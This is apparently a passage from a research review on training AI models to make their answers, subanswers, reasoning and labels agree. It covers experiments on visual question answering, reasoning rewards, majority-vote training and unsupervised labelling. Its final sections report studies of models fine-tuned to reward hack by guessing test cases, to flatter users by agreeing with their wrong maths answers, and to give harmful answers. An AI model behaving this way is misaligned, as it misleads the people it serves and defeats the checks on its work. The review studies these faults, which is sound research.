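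Khan, Kumar BG and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Question Decomposition for Zero-Shot VQA*, tried to separate the effect of the subanswers from that of the subquestions. They gave the main questions from Selvaraju and colleagues' collection to BLIP-2, a model that reads images and text, again without training it. The smaller version got 79 per cent right. Adding a subquestion with its correct answer raised this to 88.6 per cent, adding one with the model's own answer raised it to 84 per cent, and adding one with no answer raised it to 83.3 per cent. The larger version got 83.9 per cent with its own answers and 84.1 per cent with none. When the model supplied its own answers, most of the benefit seems to have come from the subquestion, which may have pointed the model to the relevant part of the picture.

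When a language model wrote the subquestions instead of people, using them on every question could lower accuracy. On one set of general-knowledge questions about images, the smaller BLIP-2 model got about half the answers wrong. Using subquestions it had written itself, it corrected 7.8 per cent of its wrong answers but changed 10.9 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones, a net loss of about 1.5 points. On a set of art questions, where 83 per cent of its first answers were wrong, similar revisions gained about 1.4 points because there were so few right answers to lose. Khan and colleagues therefore had the model reconsider only its least confident answers, and accuracy improved on all eight of their datasets. This roughly approximates revising each answer in proportion to its uncertainty.

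### Training on linked questions about images

Selvaraju and colleagues trained Pythia on their subquestions in two ways. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers. The second, SQuINT, also used correct answers to both main questions and subquestions, but added a penalty when the model attended to different parts of the image for a main question and its subquestion. The penalty compares the model's attention on the two questions, not its answers.

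The SQuINT paper defined consistency as the share of subquestions the model gets right when it gets the main question right. SQuINT raised consistency from 71.7 to 76.8 per cent, but fine-tuning alone raised it to 76.2 per cent. Accuracy on the main questions rose from 69.6 to 69.9 per cent. Across pairs of main questions and subquestions, subquestion accuracy rose by 5.8 points and main-question accuracy by about 0.4, so the training mainly taught the model to answer subquestions.

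Even that may overstate what the model learned, because a model can score well on subquestions by learning which answers are common, for example by saying "yes" most of the time. Selvaraju and colleagues guarded against this with a second, balanced set of subquestions, on which consistency was 75.7 per cent before SQuINT training and 75.8 per cent after.

Tascon-Morales et al. chose a medical task with an almost perfect combination rule. Diabetic macular oedema is an eye disease that doctors grade from 0 to 2 by looking for fatty deposits called hard exudates. An eye with no exudates is grade 0, one with exudates only outside the central region is grade 1, and one with exudates in the central region is grade 2. The main question asks for the grade, and the subquestions ask whether there are exudates anywhere in the image or in a particular part of it.

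Their penalty for each linked pair is

H(sub) × max(0, γ − H(main)),

where H is minus the natural log of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and γ is a threshold. With γ = 1, a model that gives the correct grade 90 per cent and the correct subanswer 50 per cent pays about 0.62. If it raises the subanswer to 90 per cent, it pays 0.09. It could also escape the penalty completely by lowering the correct grade to 30 per cent, because H(main) would then exceed 1. The ordinary loss on the correct grade discourages this. The penalty depends on correct labels at both levels, so it doesn't test what agreement between the model's own answers could achieve.

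Training with the penalty raised consistency from 89.2 to 94.2 per cent and overall accuracy from 81.5 to 83.5 per cent. Accuracy on grading questions rose only from 80.2 to 80.7 per cent. The test set has about 131 of these questions, so that is less than one more correct answer. Most of the overall improvement came from better answers about parts of the image.

The follow-up, *Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency*, penalises violations of known implications and also trains on correct answers. The table shows its results for the eye images and for a model called LXMERT on everyday photographs, alongside the two earlier experiments. The follow-up measures consistency differently, by counting how many implications the answers satisfy.

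| Experiment | Consistency | Overall accuracy | Main-question accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuINT, photographs | 71.7% → 76.8% | 65.0% → 64.7% | 69.6% → 69.9% |
| Tascon-Morales et al., eye images | 89.2% → 94.2% | 81.5% → 83.5% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| *Logical Implications*, photographs | 76.2% → 78.8% | 75.1% → 75.2% | Not reported |
| *Logical Implications*, eye images | 90.0% → 95.8% | 81.2% → 83.6% | 78.2% → 80.2% |

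The last row has the largest accuracy gain on main questions, two points, but the accuracy of the model trained without the penalty varied by about as much between training runs. On the photographs, the penalty removed 4,553 of 5,771 inconsistencies and introduced 1,562 new ones, while accuracy barely changed. As the penalty increased, consistency kept rising, but accuracy rose slightly and then fell.

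None of these experiments trains a model to revise only its answers and then only its subanswers on the same task. Self-CTRL trained in both directions, but it compared a model's rules with its behaviour. The closest thing is a baseline in the follow-up, where the researchers did no training and flipped one of LXMERT's finished yes-or-no answers whenever two conflicted.

| Change to conflicting pairs | Consistency | Accuracy |
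|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 75.1% |
| Flip the first answer | 71.9% | 73.8% |
| Flip the second answer | 87.6% | 65.8% |
| Flip one at random | 76.0% | 69.7% |

The direction of the flips changed accuracy by eight points, and the flips that raised consistency the most also lowered accuracy the most. If the implication holds, a conflict means that one of the answers is wrong, but flipping the correct one makes both wrong. A flip can also lower consistency, because an answer that belongs to several pairs may then conflict with the answer in another pair.

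### Matching the reasoning to the final answer

Recent work on language models tends to compare a model's final answer with the reasoning it wrote just before. This is a weaker check than comparing the final answer with the model's answers to subquestions asked in separate contexts, but it can still show whether rewarding agreement makes answers more accurate.

*CLARity* addresses a problem caused by ordinary training. Rewarding a model for correct answers to multiple-choice questions from a Chinese law exam raised its accuracy, but also raised the share of responses with logical fallacies from 7 to 31 per cent. Typically, the reasoning supported one option and the model chose another. *CLARity* penalises this mismatch while still rewarding correct answers. It also makes easy training questions harder by regrouping their options.

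The paper reports that the share of answers both correct and consistent with the reasoning rose 7.5 points, from 51.4 to 58.9 per cent, averaged over law and medicine. Consistency rose from 75.3 to 91.8 per cent, but accuracy alone rose only from 61.1 to 61.3 per cent, and without the regrouped questions it fell to 59.3 per cent.

| Training | Consistent, right | Consistent, wrong | Inconsistent, right | Inconsistent, wrong |
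|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 951 | 513 | 285 | 365 |
| *CLARity* | 1,150 | 840 | 42 | 82 |

Before the consistency training, responses that passed the check were more often right (65 per cent) than those that failed (44 per cent). Afterwards, nearly every response passed, but passing was weaker evidence of correctness, since only 58 per cent of the passing answers were right. The number of consistent wrong answers rose from 513 to 840, and total accuracy on the law questions fell by two points.

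The reward is also only as reliable as the model that checks the reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter version of that model caught 94 per cent of the inconsistencies that a much larger model found, but a 1.5-billion-parameter version caught only 40 per cent. With the weaker checker, the model being trained drifted towards short, superficial reasoning that was easy to parse, which shows that rewarding consistency can make reasoning less careful. The reasoning shortened similarly when the researchers skipped an initial stage that taught the model to discuss each option separately.

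*CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied the same mismatch in models that reason about images. Training again rewarded correct answers, with an additional score for consistency from a small classifier trained on GPT-5's judgements. Across four models and five benchmarks, inconsistency fell in 17 of 20 comparisons and accuracy rose in 15, though the median accuracy gain was only about half a point.

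The largest accuracy gain, from 51.1 to 63.4 per cent, came from the smallest model on a set of visual puzzles. Its inconsistency rate was 100 per cent before training and 99.9 per cent after, so better agreement can't explain the improvement. A larger model cut its inconsistency rate on the same puzzles from 16.3 to 3.4 per cent, but its accuracy rose by only half a percentage point.

Before the consistency training, that larger model's final answer was right in 78 per cent of inconsistent responses and 75 per cent of consistent ones, so a mismatch was no sign of a wrong answer. Cao and colleagues found more generally that when the reasoning pointed to a different answer from the final one, the final answer was more often right. Rewards for correct answers had improved the answers without improving the reasoning. When the two disagreed, revising the answer to fit the reasoning would usually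 make it worse.

Cao and colleagues also show that the consistency reward can easily dominate training. Their method samples several responses to a question and favours those that score above the group's average. Late in training, the final answers in a group are often all correct or all wrong, so the reward for correctness no longer distinguishes them. If the developer adds the two rewards together, consistency then determines which responses the method favours.

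To prevent this, they standardise the two rewards separately and give consistency a smaller weight. On one benchmark of spatial questions, they weighted consistency at 0.05 and correctness at 1. They introduced the consistency reward after 200 training steps, then reduced it and switched it off about 100 steps later. The table compares this setup with the alternatives they tried on that benchmark.

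| Training | Inconsistent responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 8.1% | 77.8% |
| *CORA* | 7.4% | 78.2% |
| *CORA* with GPT-4o-mini judging consistency | 6.0% | 75.3% |
| Both rewards simply added | 1.2% | 76.1% |

The two versions that reduced inconsistency most were less accurate than training on correct answers alone. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, 22 per cent of responses were consistent but wrong, compared with 19 per cent for *CORA*.

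*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains from another method that rewards a model's reasoning as well as its final choice, but it makes a different comparison. The method trains reward models, which judge other models' responses. The paper measures rationale consistency, the share of a human judge's reasons that the reward model also gives. For example, people preferred one of two advertisements partly because the other left out the product's name and exceeded the length limit. OpenAI's o3 gave both reasons. The smaller o3-mini preferred the same advertisement for its emoji and formatting, and matched none of the human reasons.

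In training, the reward is the product of two scores. The first is 1 if the model picks the response that people preferred and 0 otherwise. The second is higher when the model lists more of the human reasons and puts them nearer the top. Suppose people gave four reasons, and the model's first and third reasons match two of them. Precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the second score is (1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If the model picked the wrong response, the reward would be 0 whatever its reasons.

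This training beat training on preferences alone by 3 points on one benchmark and 7 on another, and raised rationale consistency from 25 to 37 per cent. But people supplied the preferred responses and the reasons, so a reward model whose reasons fully supported its own verdict would still score zero if people had given different reasons. The experiment therefore supports labelling intermediate steps as well as answers, much like the fine-tuning on subquestions that accounted for most of SQuINT's gain.

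### When agreement is certain to help

Making a model's probabilities agree with each other can reduce their error, even without correct labels. Suppose Anna and Bea are the only Dutch riders in a cycling race. A model gives a 70 per cent chance that a Dutch rider wins, but only 30 per cent to Anna and 20 per cent to Bea. Only one rider can win, so the forecasts for Anna and Bea should add up to the forecast for a Dutch win, but they fall 20 points short.

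A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between it and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows the total squared error of the three forecasts. Equal two-way revision changes the forecasts to about 63, 37 and 27 per cent, while one-way revision lowers the first to 50 per cent and leaves the other two unchanged.

| Winner | Original forecasts | Equal two-way revision | One-way revision |
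|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.620 | 0.607 | 0.780 |
| Bea | 0.820 | 0.807 | 0.980 |
| Somebody else | 0.620 | 0.607 | 0.380 |

Equal two-way revision reduces the total error whoever wins, because every possible outcome satisfies the addition rule. If 30 and 20 per cent are the true chances, one-way revision lowers the expected error by 0.04, three times as much as two-way revision, but it increases the total error whenever a Dutch rider wins.

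The guaranteed gain is a third of the squared gap, which is only 0.013 here and would be less than 0.001 for a gap of 5 points. Forecasts that already add up gain nothing, however inaccurate they are. The guarantee covers only the total squared error, so a single forecast can get worse. If Anna wins, the squared error of the forecast for a Dutch victory rises from 0.09 to about 0.13.

It also applies only to a developer who edits the three numbers directly. Training changes them by changing the model's weights, which can also alter its forecasts for every other race.

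## What happens when agreement is the only training signal?

Label-free training gives the model no correct answers from outside, so any improvement has to come from agreement or from what the model already knows. The evidence is indirect, because most label-free methods reward agreement among repeated samples, rewordings of a question, or labels for many examples, rather than between an answer and its subanswers.

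Whether a model is trained to agree with its own repeated samples or with its own subanswers, it supplies both the answer and the target, so training rewards any error that appears in both. Repeated sampling lacks the benefits of splitting a question, so its poor results may understate what a consistency check could do for a model whose subanswers are better than its answers.

### Rewarding the most common answer

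Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a method from 2025, turns majority voting into a reward. The model answers a question many times. Each response that gives the most common answer earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. Training then makes the most common answer more likely, whether or not it is right.

Suppose a model often drops a carry. When asked for 17 + 25 + 8 + 30, it answers 60 in 50 per cent of samples, 80 in 40 per cent and 90 in 10 per cent. The vote selects 60, so training rewards the wrong answer.

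He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this leads. The usual training objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current model, so a larger β means smaller changes. If p is the probability of the majority answer and c = exp(1/β), the best model for that round gives the majority answer a probability of

p′ = cp/(cp + 1 − p).

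With c = 2, the odds of answering 60 double each round. The probability of that answer rises from 50 per cent to 67, 80 and 89 per cent, while the probability of the correct answer falls from 40 per cent to 27, 16 and 9 per cent. Real training moves only part of the way towards each optimum, but in the same direction. He and colleagues prove that if one answer keeps its majority and every update makes it more likely, the model ends up giving that answer every time.

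A check against subanswers of 42 and 38 would reward 80 instead, even though 80 is the less common total.

### Why accuracy rises and then falls

Majority voting can still raise accuracy if the most common answer is usually right. For example, a model might be sampled many times on each of 100 questions. On 60 of them, the correct answer is the most common one and appears in 55 per cent of samples. On the other 40, a wrong answer is the most common, and the correct one appears in 30 per cent of samples. Overall, the model is right 45 per cent of the time. If training makes it give only its majority answers, it will be right 60 per cent of the time, but it will no longer give the correct answer to any of the other 40 questions.

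He et al. observed the early gain when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open language model, on about 17,000 maths problems. On three sets of competition problems, training on majority votes at first matched or beat training on correct answers. Then accuracy fell while the reward for agreement kept rising. They tuned four settings across five label-free rewards, and nearly every combination eventually got worse. The most stable settings only delayed the collapse to around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

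The other rewards were based on the model's confidence instead of a vote, and some failed differently. Rewarding the probability of a whole response led to very short answers, because each extra word lowers the product of the probabilities. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

The calculation with 100 questions predicts that accuracy will level off at 60 per cent rather than fall. For a majority to switch from right to wrong, training on some questions must change the answers to others. He and colleagues suspect that large datasets shift the model's behaviour as a whole, while small ones cause only local changes. The model didn't collapse when they trained it for 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems, but it did with 512 or more. Its KL divergence from the original model was also about twice as large with 512 problems as with 32.

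In one experiment, the model was trained separately on each of 25 problems with a confidence reward. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident in its original answer.

They also picked 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40 per cent of its samples. After 100 training steps, the majority answer was still wrong on every problem, and the samples were converging on it, but accuracy on two other sets of problems had gone up. A higher test score therefore doesn't show that training corrected the wrong answers it had rewarded.

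Part of an early gain can also come from learning how to format an answer. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) had a 3-billion-parameter model write its own problems and rewarded it for giving the majority answer. Its accuracy rose from 79.1 to 94.8 per cent on three-digit multiplication and from 44 to 60 per cent on linear equations. Rewarding only correct formatting raised the initial scores to 82.6 and 55.3 per cent, so formatting could account for about a fifth of the first gain and 70 per cent of the second.

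Label-free rewards may last longer when checking an answer is easier than producing it. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, by having the model judge its own solutions. Around step 200, the judgements became less accurate as the model found wrong solutions that it judged correct. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. A consistency check with easy subquestions may have more in common with this experiment than with a vote, although few questions have answers as easy to check as a Countdown solution.

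### Agreement across languages

In *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026) rewarded a model for giving the same answer to a problem in different languages. The model itself translated 1,000 English maths problems and answered every version several times. The reward for each answer was the logarithm of its average frequency across the languages.

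This target can differ from the most common answer in a single language. Suppose a model answers 80 in 90 per cent of its English samples, but in Swahili it answers 60 half the time and 80 only 20 per cent of the time. Averaged over the two languages, the frequency of 80 is 55 per cent and that of 60 is 25 per cent. Training therefore pushes the Swahili answers towards 80, whereas a vote among the Swahili samples alone would push them towards 60.

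On a multilingual maths test, average accuracy rose by 7.8, 15.1 and 21.7 percentage points for models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. But the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 19.8 to 17.6 per cent in Swahili, and the smallest model fell from 52.4 to 50.3 per cent in English, its best language. Like two-way revision, averaging can pull good answers towards bad ones as well as bad answers towards good ones.

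### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), the method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looks for agreement among the labels of a whole dataset. The task might be to mark each of 2,560 proposed solutions to maths problems as true or false. ICM gives a set of labels the score

U = α × Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − contradictions.

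The sum measures mutual predictability. For each example xᵢ, the model estimates the probability of the label yᵢ given the other examples and their labels. If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 for three solutions, their logarithms add up to −0.43. If a different set of labels gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the sum is −2.30. The first set scores higher because its labels seem to follow a single idea that the model can recognise.

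Labelling everything "true" would also be very predictable, so the score subtracts a penalty for contradictions. Two solutions to the same problem can't both be right if their final answers differ. When the task is to compare two responses, they can't each be better than the other. Apart from the task description, these rules are the main outside knowledge the method uses.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

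1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, or one it has already labelled, and gives it the label the model finds most likely in view of the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent ways of labelling the two examples and keeps the best-scoring one.
4. It accepts the change if U rises. If U falls by d, it accepts the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks during the search.

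Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor start. A change that lowers U by 5 has a 61 per cent chance of acceptance at first, but only about 2 per cent by the thousandth step. The third step is necessary because maximising U alone left many contradictions. With α starting at 50, a contradiction lowers U no more than a fall of a few hundredths in the sum of the logarithms does.

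Fine-tuning on ICM's labels matched fine-tuning on correct labels in two tasks, judging maths solutions and recognising common misconceptions. It beat fine-tuning on crowdworkers' labels in choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses. ICM was 80 per cent accurate at telling which of two blog posts a man wrote, the same as with correct labels, while people were 60 per cent accurate.

The researchers also used ICM to train a reward model, which scored 75.0 per cent on a standard test, compared with 72.2 per cent for one trained on human labels. An assistant trained with the ICM reward model won 60 per cent of comparisons against one trained with the human-supervised reward model. Anthropic's released version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer on more data, won 92 per cent against the same opponent.

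Most of the method's performance came from mutual predictability, and the consistency rules kept the search from settling on a trivial solution. Without the rules, performance on common misconceptions was only moderately worse, but on the helpfulness task the search almost always gave every example the same label.

Even when all the initial labels were wrong, ICM's accuracy fell only moderately, because later steps could revise them. But ICM can't find a concept that isn't already prominent in the model. For example, it failed to learn a preference for poems about the sun. A prominent concept can still be the wrong one, as Canavan and colleagues found with political leaning. ICM also struggles with long inputs, since the model has to read many labelled examples at once.

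### Models that already misbehave

At the UK AI Security Institute, Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what agreement does to a model that starts with a known fault. They fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to produce 108 misbehaving versions. Each version had one of four faults:

- **Reward hacking:** exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.
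- **Emergent misalignment:** giving harmful answers on many subjects after training on risky financial advice.
- **Spurious correlation:** rating a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambience.
- **Sycophancy:** agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a maths problem.

They then applied seven consistency methods. Five have the model produce its own new training examples. The other two train the model to respond to a prompt with a misleading cue as it would without the cue. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in how often the models with up to 20 billion parameters misbehaved.

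| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the most probable of three answers | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Generate answers in three ways and keep the one a ranking model prefers | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Keep answers that match in another format | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Have the model improve its draft | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
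| Attach the model's own score to its answer | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| Match the output without the cue | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| Match the internal activations without the cue | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |

Results varied widely between runs, so Africa and Mani also counted the runs in which each fault became less common. With the largest models included, emergent misalignment fell in 72 per cent of runs and reward hacking in 63 per cent. Spurious correlation fell in half, as expected by chance, and sycophancy fell in only 25 per cent.

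Models trained with the methods in the last two rows averaged only 26 and 28 per cent on MMLU, a general knowledge test where guessing gives 25 per cent. Models trained with the other five methods averaged about 52 per cent. Some of the large drop in reward hacking in the last two rows may therefore reflect a loss of ability.

Africa and Mani first considered whether the methods choose the wrong training examples. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user in 60 per cent of samples, and those samples always score higher than corrections. If training keeps the best of three samples, it keeps a correction only when all three are corrections, so 1 − 0.4³ = 94 per cent of the training examples are sycophantic. If the score is unrelated to sycophancy, the share stays at 60 per cent. Selection strengthens a fault when faulty answers score higher, and the effect grows with the number of samples.

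The scores were only weakly related to the faults. Choosing among more candidates didn't reliably reduce reward hacking, and training on a single candidate often worked as well or better. Africa and Mani also trained four of the models on one answer per question, without scoring or selection. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points, so fine-tuning on a model's own output can reduce it without a consistency check.

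Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points in that test, which suggests that selecting or revising answers contributed to the increases in the table. The evidence for this is weaker, because in direct comparisons on the same models, only the method that matches answers across formats increased sycophancy significantly more than training on a single answer.

Africa and Mani propose that training on agreement removes erratic faults but preserves consistent ones. Reward hacking took many forms, such as guessing test cases or repeating a question to inflate a count. Sycophantic answers nearly always followed the same pattern of praise and confirmation, so they agreed with one another in every format. Results from the largest models give this explanation some support. At 70 billion parameters, the five methods that produce training examples increased reward hacking in all ten runs, by an average of 23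 points, possibly because larger models exploit flaws more consistently. But these runs covered only two models, with one random seed each.

### Which starting conditions matter?

The most informative comparisons apply the same method to different starting models. In Africa and Mani's study, the five methods that produce training examples increased sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. In the version already trained on human feedback, the average change was −0.2 points. Earlier work had reduced sycophancy with the two methods that use misleading cues. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. An ordinary model usually answers well when there is no cue, so copying that answer helps. Their models were already sycophantic without a cue, so copying preserved the sycophancy.

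He et al. found a similar contrast with majority voting. By step 200, the rewards for Qwen2.5-1.5B almost never matched the correct ones. For a related model with extra supervised training, more than 80 per cent still matched at the end.

The paper suggests a short trial run to measure how well a model's confidence tracks the truth. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority voting also gained more from later training on correct answers. Measuring collapse requires knowing the correct answers, because the paper defines it as the point where fewer than 1 per cent of the rewards match the correct ones. The paper nonetheless presents this as a test that needs no labels.

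The effect of training an answer and its subanswers to agree depends on how often both contain the same error before training. Suppose a model misreads the 8 on a blurred receipt as 18 in 60 per cent of samples, independently each time, both when it adds up the whole receipt and when it adds the subtotal 8 + 30. The misread total of 90 then agrees with the subanswers 60 per cent of the time, and the correct total of 80 agrees 40 per cent of the time, so training both levels to agree makes the misreading more common. If the model misread the number in only 40 per cent of samples, the same training would make the misreading rarer. A majority vote has the same tipping point at 50 per cent, so splitting the question offers no protection against this error.

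Splitting protects against the dropped carry, which affects only the long sum. To deal with the misreading as well, someone has to work out that 8 + 30 is 38 and keep that answer fixed during training, which means the training now uses a label.
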